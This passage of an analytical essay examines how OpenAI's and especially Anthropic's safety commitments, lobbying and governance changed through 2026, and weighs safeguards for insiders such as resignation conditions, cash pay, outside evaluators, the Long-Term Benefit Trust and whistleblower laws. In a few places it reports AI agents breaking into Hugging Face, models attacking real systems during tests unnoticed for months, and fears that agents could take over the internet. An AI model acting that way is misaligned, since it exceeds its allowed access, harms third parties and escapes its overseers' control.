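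Altman's views may also have changed less than his testimony did. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk. So the company was resisting strict rules for its own products before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI in 2024, similarly complained that their former boss had repeatedly called for regulation but then opposed SB 1047. This looks more like ordinary corporate lobbying than a change in anyone's beliefs.

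In June 2026 OpenAI said that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This position gives government a larger role than the company's 2025 submission did, but it is also an argument against any one company choosing to slow down.

### Anthropic and the frontier

Mikhail Samin, who published a critique of Anthropic in 2025, argues that its leaders broke the company's founding promise. They originally said that safety research needed models close to the state of the art, and that they shouldn't race ahead of other developers or stir up excitement about giant models. Two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, understood from Dario Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that the company would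 build leading models for research but release only second-best ones.

Anthropic's releases fitted that description until March 2024, when it launched Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the best models then available. Some employees later said that holding back had been a general aim and never a commitment. Nobody has published a document containing the promise, so the investors may have heard more than Amodei meant. Still, three people came away with the same impression, which was useful to a company that needed money and staff from people worried about AI. But in a pitch to other investors, which TechCrunch reported in April 2023, Anthropic claimed that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

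Amodei now says he has learned repeatedly that his "race to the top" works far better at the frontier. If so, his change of position reflects learning. But the practice that other companies most clearly copied was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), and OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, when Anthropic's best model was still weaker than GPT-4. The best-known example therefore shows that a company can set a standard without having the strongest model. Amodei may have better examples that outsiders can't see.

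Co-optation explains Anthropic's move to compete at the frontier better than it explains the company's other changes. The founders knew from the start that competing there would speed up the field, and Amodei still says that it does. But they came to give more weight to a safety benefit that is hard to measure, and pursuing it also makes the company richer. The main rival explanation is competition, because investors might not have paid for ever larger models from a company that planned to stay behind. That explains why Anthropic had to change its position in order to grow, but not why growing was good for safety.

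### The promise to pause

The first version of the RSP came closest to a binding promise to stop. Anthropic weakened it in several steps.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promised to pause training or delay release if its models outgrew its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause |
| October 2024 | Removed the promise to plan for a pause, and the promise to define the next level of danger tests before they were needed; added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
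| May 2025 | Narrowed the security standard for its next model, a week before release, so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights |
| February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral pause in version 3, and said it would delay development if it had a clear lead and thought the risk of catastrophe significant |

According to Samin, Anthropic did not announce either removal in October 2024, and later acknowledged only one, in a list of changes that gave the wrong version. The company did explain version 3, saying that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder,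 told Time that stopping would not help anyone.

The argument about rivals was not new. Anthropic's 2023 policy already had an exception for an emergency in which a rogue state was scaling up AI recklessly, so the company had considered dangerous competitors and decided that ordinary competition did not justify an exception. The other reasons were at least partly new. In 2023 Anthropic could hope that its policy would become a model for laws, and it had not yet tried to prove that a very capable model was safe.

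Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the lack of laws. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that he thinks the race might have stayed calmer if the companies had lobbied to make their own promises legally binding. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, which asked California to weaken a safety bill in 2024, though other companies and investors fought that bill much harder.

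A pause had also become more expensive. Anthropic's valuation rose nearly twentyfold between early 2024 and February 2026, so a pause that cost the same share of it would have cost nearly twenty times as much. The company promised to pause when doing so would have cost far less, and withdrew the promise before it had to pause. Shaya Zarkesh saw the same change from inside and attributed it to competitive pressure.

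Competition explains most of the changes in version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company acknowledges. Version 3 also added regular public reports on risk and some outside review, and a policy that describes what a company will do is more useful than a stricter one it would abandon. The 2024 changes look worse because the company made them quietly, which it would have had little reason to do if it had a good reason for dropping its promises. Chris Painter of METR offered a more worrying explanation than greed for version 3. He told Time that the change suggested the company was moving into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models.

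### What Anthropic asked lawmakers to do

In July 2023 Amodei asked the Senate to require tests and audits at regular points during training, and to make models pass certain standards before release. A year later, a similar California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue over inadequate ones. Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked lawmakers to let the state sue only when a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that nobody knew the best practices yet, and that applying its own RSP to a single product launch had revealed many ambiguities.

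This reason was based on experience, but it also protected Anthropic from lawsuits. By Samin's count, lawmakers fully met five of the company's nine requests and partly met three. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A defender of the company replied to Samin that Anthropic had tried to turn a strong bill with no chance of becoming law into a weaker one with some chance.

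Samin also says that Anthropic's leaders first told staff that state laws would create a harmful patchwork, and reduced their opposition to SB 1047 after staff objected. He relies partly on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check this. If it is true, it is a good example of what Selznick called informal co-optation, in which an organisation adjusts to people whose support it needs. Samin treats the company's better conduct as a way to keep up its image with its staff. But if Anthropic behaves better because its staff insist, they are doing what they joined to do, and the company would probably behave worse if they left.

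By 2025 Anthropic was asking for much less than Amodei had in 2023. Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but wanted any rules to focus narrowly on transparency. Jack Clark, a co-founder, warned that a New York bill, the RAISE Act, posed a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's supporters replied that it applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models. Samin calls Clark's claim a lie. Clark may have misread the bill, but as policy chief he could easily have checked it.

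In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's next attempt at an AI safety law, which mainly required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The company still preferred a federal law but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). Lawmakers had already given up some safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the bill.

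The endorsement drew criticism from the White House. David Sacks, its AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The company kept its position, which is hard to explain if it wanted only to please the government. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported Amodei's reply that the law spared startups.

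In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei conceded that asking only for transparency had not been enough. He said that nothing more had seemed possible, and that new evidence now justified asking for more. His explanation is mainly political, and the timing supports it, since Anthropic asked for strict rules in 2023, weaker ones when Washington became hostile, and strict ones again in 2026. It also means that the company's public requests were a poor guide to what its leaders thought was necessary. Those requests also influenced which rules seemed possible.

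### The leaked draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October Politico obtained a confidential draft of the federal law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

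Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have had independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, examine AI companies and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could have paid the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

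Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

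Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the statement with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that some members of Congress would not support any bill that left state laws untouched, and that the ideas in Amodei's latest essay were too new to put into legal language. He also said that the damage thresholds came straight from California law.

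That last point is true but misleading, because a threshold that works for reporting can be far too high for government intervention. SB 53 uses those figures to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose. Under the draft, the government could intervene only if the danger reached those figures and was also imminent.

Cimino also compared the power to block a model with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz pointed out that a US court can restrain an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a stronger power than the draft contained. He added that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. That is a reason for concern, because in the experiments on auditors, people who imagined working for a company judged its accounts more favorably.

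The draft is good evidence that commercial interests influenced Anthropic's lobbying. It is weaker evidence about what the company's founders believed, because lobbyists draft what they think lawmakers will accept, and Anthropic had little time to turn its newest ideas into law. But on almost every disputed point, the compromise favoured AI companies.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control AI. Fourteen months later he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

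Learning explains this change better than co-optation does. Both reasons were new, outsiders could check at least the break-in, and staff at several frontier companies had already asked for a slowdown in the July letter. Anthropic's own interests explain the change less well, because a slowdown would have served them in both 2023 and 2026. The pause proposed in 2023, a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, would have given Anthropic time to catch up with OpenAI. Amodei still thinks it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 Anthropic was ahead, and a slowdown that bound everyone would have helped it stay there.

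Anthropic began to change its position in June 2026, when it said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that only days earlier the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell its shares. The timing is suggestive at most. A company may want to look responsible or make its product sound powerful before it approaches investors, but talk of pausing development is an odd way to attract them.

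Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models attacked real systems during tests (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Among leading companies, only OpenAI had disclosed such a pause before. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, says the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If companies do push each other towards caution, the pressure sometimes comes from the company that Anthropic's staff consider less careful, in this case OpenAI.

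In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. It also postponed its next pretraining run from November to January and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants for every company.

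Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait per model generation so small that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver should stop. He now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If, as he assumes, six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, the waits would add only 84 days.

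Investors don't seem to have expected a large sacrifice either. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that the shares rose sharply on the day the essay appeared. Parekh reported a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, which would have added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors who expected the measures to be expensive would have been more likely to sell.

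Politics may have encouraged Amodei to propose AI rules. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress and had called for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company that expects regulation benefits from proposing the terms. But Amodei published his first essay in September, before the election, when President Trump was still dismissing calls for regulation.

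Amodei still rejects a pause. He wrote that he believes companies can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Samin had already asked what would change Anthropic's mind. In 2023 the company said it should always act as if making AI safe might be very hard, unless it had enough evidence otherwise. It has not published what evidence would convince its leaders that safe development is impossible, so nobody can tell whether they would recognise such evidence. This may be Samin's most useful criticism, because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources or on assuming bad motives.

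### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what Anthropic had become and listed nine of its recent actions. He began with its new chip design team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude's lead role in 26% of its AI development tasks. He then criticised version 3 of the RSP and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he said did not restrict the company's internal use of its models at all. He ended with a letter telling Congress that the hacking incidents came from a misconfiguration and not from misaligned goals, the comment about doing safety "from second place", and the draft bill.

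Amodei thanked Calvin and said companies like his should face harsh criticism nearly every day. According to Mowshowitz, he called the first four items ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the two policies as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them.

Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that lost it money or political favour. They included supporting SB 53, blocking biological misuse aggressively, delaying the release of its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also cited the company's support for export controls, its clash with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude, and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepted that these actions had hurt Anthropic's interests, but thought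 other legitimate considerations had forced it to act in several cases.

Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's shows that the company will give up money and influence for safety, and Calvin's shows that it is also building AI faster than before. Amodei called this a consequence of Anthropic's long-held strategy. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of hypocrisy, but not against the objections of people who think the strategy is wrong or who joined when the company described it differently.

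Amodei observed that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every sacrifice. This makes such suspicion impossible to disprove. Critics could avoid the problem by saying in advance which sacrifices would change their minds. Anthropic could likewise say which of its current positions it would not give up to stay ahead.

The three mistakes Amodei admitted all favoured Anthropic. If the company's errors were equally likely to favour it or the public, all three would favour it one time in eight. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because Calvin was looking for actions that favoured the company. It is more telling that outsiders noticed the mistakes and made the company reconsider, although the letter and the draft bill had presumably passed through several people at Anthropic who cared about safety.

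## Safeguards: personal commitments, laws and company rules

Anthropic's safety-minded staff did not prevent the mistakes that Amodei admitted, so good intentions inside a company need support. Insiders can make important decisions before they come under pressure, companies can reduce that pressure, and legislators can protect people who speak up.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Self-justification and the effectiveness trap are strongest when people put off deciding what they would refuse to accept. Precommitment means making a decision binding in advance, so that later pressure cannot easily reverse it. The philosopher Jon Elster's standard example, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver that treated cocaine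 addicts. A patient who was a doctor could write a letter to the state medical board confessing the addiction and leave it with the clinic, which would send it if a random test found cocaine.

An insider can precommit by writing down the conditions under which they will resign. Compare these two:

- "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously."
- "I have saved a copy of the company's safety policy of 1 December 2026. If the company drops one of its safeguards and puts nothing as strict in its place, I will resign within 30 days. On 1 June and 1 December each year Helen Marsh, my former tutor, who owns no shares in AI companies, will compare the current policy with my copy and tell me in writing whether this has happened."

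An employee could keep the vague promise forever without resigning, because there will always be some sign that the company takes safety seriously. The precise promise has a trigger anyone can observe, a date the employee can't postpone, and a judge with no stake. It relies on public documents, so Marsh needs no confidential information. Someone who joined Anthropic at the start of 2024 with a condition like this would have had to face it that December, after the company removed its promise to plan for a pause.

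The precise condition would also miss a company that kept its policy but ignored it. A condition about secret test results would cover that, but a colleague on another team would have to check whether it had been met. Marsh also has nothing like the clinic's letter. The employee could give her a signed statement to publish if they stay after the condition is met, which would make staying embarrassing.

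Some evidence suggests that such devices work. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but the whole group offered the account was about three percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and the difference remained in surprise tests after a year. Low sign-up limits how many people such a safeguard can protect, and the AI staff who write resignation conditions may be the ones who need them least.

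A written condition for leaving could matter even if its effect is moderate. In the earlier example of a researcher waiting to see whether the company adopts a safety rule, waiting a year was worthwhile only if the researcher had more than about a 43% chance of leaving if the company refused. If a written condition raised that chance from 25% to 60%, the value of waiting would rise from about −0.6 units to +0.6.

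### Why not to bind oneself too tightly

Rigid commitments can stop people from learning. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin that he could not name a level of AI capability at which he would stop. He said his decision would depend on whether the AI showed signs of malice, how good the safeguards were, and whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act or just make them laugh. He was speaking for himself, not the company. Amodei likewise defended dropping Anthropic's pause commitment as necessary flexibility.

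The Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity to charity faced the same problem on a smaller scale. The pledge was legally binding and did not allow political donations. The employee later thought it might have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good.

A rule is better than judging each case as it comes only if

h × k × H > f × L

The chance that the employee should leave is h, the chance that they would talk themselves into staying is k, and the harm of staying is H. The chance that the rule requires them to leave when they should stay is f, and the loss from leaving wrongly is L. Suppose h is 20%, H is 10 units, f is 10% and L is 5 units. If k is 50%, the rule prevents 1 unit of harm and causes 0.5. If k is 20%, it prevents only 0.4 units and still causes 0.5, so the employee would do better without it.

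People who are good at resisting self-deception have less need of a rule, but they are poor judges of their own ability to resist it. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein had students bargain over a motorcycle accident and reported that reading about self-serving bias did not make the students less biased.

A compromise is to make resignation the default. When the trigger occurs, the employee resigns unless they can point to evidence that did not exist when they wrote the condition and persuade Marsh that it matters. They may rewrite the condition at any time, but the new version takes effect six months later. This lets them act on what they learn but makes it hard to change the rule just when it would apply.

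### Savings, shares and donations

Savings make it easier to leave. Insiders can estimate how long they could go without a salary by dividing the money they hold outside their employer's shares by what they spend in a year. Someone with $300,000 in cash who spends $150,000 a year can manage for two years, while a colleague with the same savings who spends $400,000 a year can manage for nine months. However much they have saved, foreign researchers on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, normally have 60 days after their job ends to find a new sponsor or leave the country. They should talk to a lawyer, and perhaps to another employer, before there is any dispute.

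Declining equity removes the direct financial conflict of interest, but it is expensive and doesn't affect loyalty to the team. Giving shares away is more popular, partly because Anthropic matches donations. An employee who helps colleagues plan their donations reported that the match is 3:1 on up to 50% of equity for relatively early staff and 1:1 on up to 25% for later staff, though the details vary.

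The table shows what happens to an employee with $10 million of equity if the share price falls by 20%. It assumes that the company's match is in shares and that the charity has not yet sold any.

| | Employee keeps | Charity receives | Employee's loss | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $10 million | nothing | $2 million | none |
| Later staff, 25% pledged, 1:1 match | $7.5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
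| Early staff, 50% pledged, 3:1 match | $5 million | $20 million | $1 million | $4 million |

A pledge reduces the employee's personal loss, but the match can more than double the total amount that depends on the company's success. For an early employee who cares about the charity's money as much as their own, a 20% fall costs $5 million instead of $2 million. Donation pledges therefore guard well against greed but poorly against altruistic bias. The same employee believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to exercise more options so that they could give more later, which left them even more exposed to the share price.

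The bias would shrink if donors gave early and the charity sold the shares straight away. Donors would have to accept that the price might keep rising after the sale.

### Public views and outside advisers

Team loyalty calls for different safeguards, because colleagues can sway someone who has no financial stake. In a 1955 experiment, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Students who had written down their own judgement first went along with the group much less often. This supports publishing one's views before joining a company, though the same commitment would probably have made the students slower to agree with a group that was right.

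Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish without its approval. He needs approval to write about his own work at the company. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. That condition is useful, but it would be easier to check if he had said how much writing he expected to do.

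Carlsmith also planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views on AI. Contact alone may not be enough if he has come to see outsiders as uninformed, as Ellsberg warned Kissinger that he would. In Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment, having students list the weaknesses in their own side's case cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $22,000 to under $5,000. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% in a control group. Before every major release, an outside adviser could ask an insider to write the best case against the release and share as much of that case as confidentiality allows.

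Advisers have their own biases. A friend who campaigns against AI companies will tend to conclude that every condition has been met, and one who hopes for a job at the company will tend to conclude that none has, so two advisers who usually disagree would be better than one.

Staff who are afraid to object alone can also act together. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed "information escrows", in which a neutral party keeps a complaint sealed until enough other people have made similar ones. Employees could use one to pledge, for example, to stop work on a model if 200 colleagues do too. This would reduce the risk for the first person to object. If staff at rival companies joined, it would also weaken the argument that stopping only helps a competitor. The method needs an escrow holder whom everyone trusts, and no frontier company's staff seem to have tried it.

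### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The easiest safeguard is to disclose a personal stake. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosure can make advice worse. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated its value with suggestions from advisers who had a better look. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

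Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if they kept their incentive secret, and about $24 if the participants knew of it. Participants who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the greater exaggeration. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore thought that disclosure might make advisers feel free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. Advisers might also exaggerate more because they expected participants to discount their advice.

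Later experiments showed when disclosure helps. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when the information came from a third party or when people could decide in private. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias if recipients could punish bad advisers. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, more of them declined if they would have to disclose it.

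AI companies could apply these results by letting staff decline shares without losing pay, and then publishing which safety committee members hold shares. A line at the end of a blog post saying the author owns equity probably achieves little. All these experiments involved strangers and small sums, so they are a better guide to which kinds of disclosure to try than to how large the benefit would be.

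### Cash pay, recusal and outside evaluators

A company could pay safety staff entirely in cash. The closest precedent is auditing, where US rules forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit. The cash should be paid with the salary, because money that vests monthly gives people the same reason to stay silent and employed as vesting shares do. Once the share price has risen, cash looks much less generous than shares, which would bring back Carlsmith's worry about losing strong researchers to capabilities work. No frontier AI company seems to have published such a scheme for its safety staff.

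Cash pay would also leave untouched the bias that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in auditors who owned no shares.

Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest stay out of a decision, works when a board has a single conflicted director. It works badly at a company where nearly everybody owns shares, because almost nobody would be left to approve a release. A more practical safeguard is to give at least one person without shares the power to delay a release.

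Outside evaluators can check facts that confidentiality agreements hide from everyone else, but how they are chosen and paid strongly affects how accurately they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

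This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of the safeguards here, because it comes from the behaviour of real inspectors. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so repeated tests might catch fewer errors in AI evaluations. But the lesson about payment applies to Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have let companies pay their evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share filing as a promise to go ahead with embedded evaluators on its own but to wait for the whole industry before carrying out the rest of Amodei's slowdown plan. That makes outside evaluation the part of the plan most likely to be tested soon.

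### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Few safeguards apply to the leaders, who have the largest stakes and the most power. Anthropic's main safeguard at that level is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would elect and remove a growing number of its directors. The Trust would at first elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of seven, and the seven co-founders control the election of the other three through their special share.

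Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors (Zinner 2026, in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model (loops 2026, a pseudonymous writer, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The Trust can replace directors, and the new directors could then replace the chief executive or change the company's course. The Trust does not run the company or approve releases itself.

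The Trust's majority is less secure than it looks because one of its four seats has a special rule. If the Trust picks a new director for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. If the employees side with the board, the Trust has secure control of only three of the seven seats. Employees vote through a class of shares that excludes the co-founders and has no financial value (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), but most of them also own ordinary equity.

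An employee vote could protect safety if staff worry about it more than the board does. It could also lead to a repeat of November 2023, when a staff revolt at OpenAI defeated directors who had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive.

Stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. This is a sensible way to make a commitment while still learning, and resembles a resignation condition that becomes harder to rewrite as the decision approaches. But Anthropic did not give the size of the majority in its announcement, and loops noted in October 2026 that the trust agreement was still not public. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had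 never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter call the failsafe a "kill switch" and consider it the best part of the design. They compare the Trust with two groups of directors that investors could not remove. The first was the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, who tried to end its sales in Israel in 2021. Its owner, Unilever, overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell there permanently. The second was the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter argue that both groups hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

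Fried told Fortune that he expects Anthropic's trustees to back off if investors strongly object (Gioino 2026, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). That reassures investors, but it is the main weakness for anyone who wants the Trust to stop a dangerous model, since investors will object most when a pause is most expensive. Fried and Reiter also have only two cases, and the outside review of OpenAI's crisis found that the board had not acted out of concern for safety.

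OpenAI's current structure formally gives its overseers more power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and the Foundation's safety committee can block the company's actions on safety grounds. But every Foundation director except one also sits on the company's board, so the same people would have to overrule their own decisions.

Who the trustees are may matter more than their powers. The first five included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. By October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty (Lichtenberg 2026, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a good-governance body rather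 than an AI safety one. Independent trustees with no background in AI safety have little reason to favour the company, but they depend on it to explain its test results.

The Trust had also left one of its four board seats empty since May. Under the pre-IPO rules, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei had the deciding vote if the six directors split evenly. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and there is no public record of the trustees objecting. They may have agreed with the decision, or influenced it in private. If the trustees published a note on each major change to the safety policy, outsiders could tell whether they had considered it.

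### The right to warn and whistleblower laws

Insiders who have run out of internal options need protection to raise concerns outside their organization. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of frontier companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, signed the "right to warn" letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many AI dangers are not yet illegal.

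The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent body. They would allow open criticism that respects trade secrets. They would not punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

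Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI dropped most of the non-disparagement clauses in its exit agreements, and Anthropic allows former staff to raise safety concerns. No frontier company seems to have accepted the last principle, on employees going public after other channels fail. Companies can fairly object that an employee could misjudge whether those channels had failed and publish something that helps an attacker.

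Some of the letter's other requests are now law. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
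| EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | Protection has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill from May 2025, with no sign that Congress has passed it | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

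SB 53 bars companies from punishing covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with authority over them. It also bans contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law's main weakness is its narrow coverage. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not count as a covered employee, and a contractor would not.

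The list of recipients also omits journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not obviously have protected Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR. Adding evaluators invited by the company would close this gap without also covering journalists.

The EU whistleblower directive protects more people, and it sometimes protects those who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it covers breaches of the law, so a warning about a legal but reckless release might not be protected. Member states apply it through their own laws, and an American employee in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

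The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. It would let people who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and double back pay, and would bar companies from making staff sign these rights away. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

No US law bans non-disparagement agreements altogether. California allows them in severance deals only if staff remain free to discuss unlawful conduct at work, which does little for someone worried about a model release that breaks no law. Under a federal rule, companies may not stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI's agreements had broken this rule. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may not offer ordinary staff severance pay in return for broad promises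 of silence. That ruling does not cover supervisors, and a later board could reverse it.

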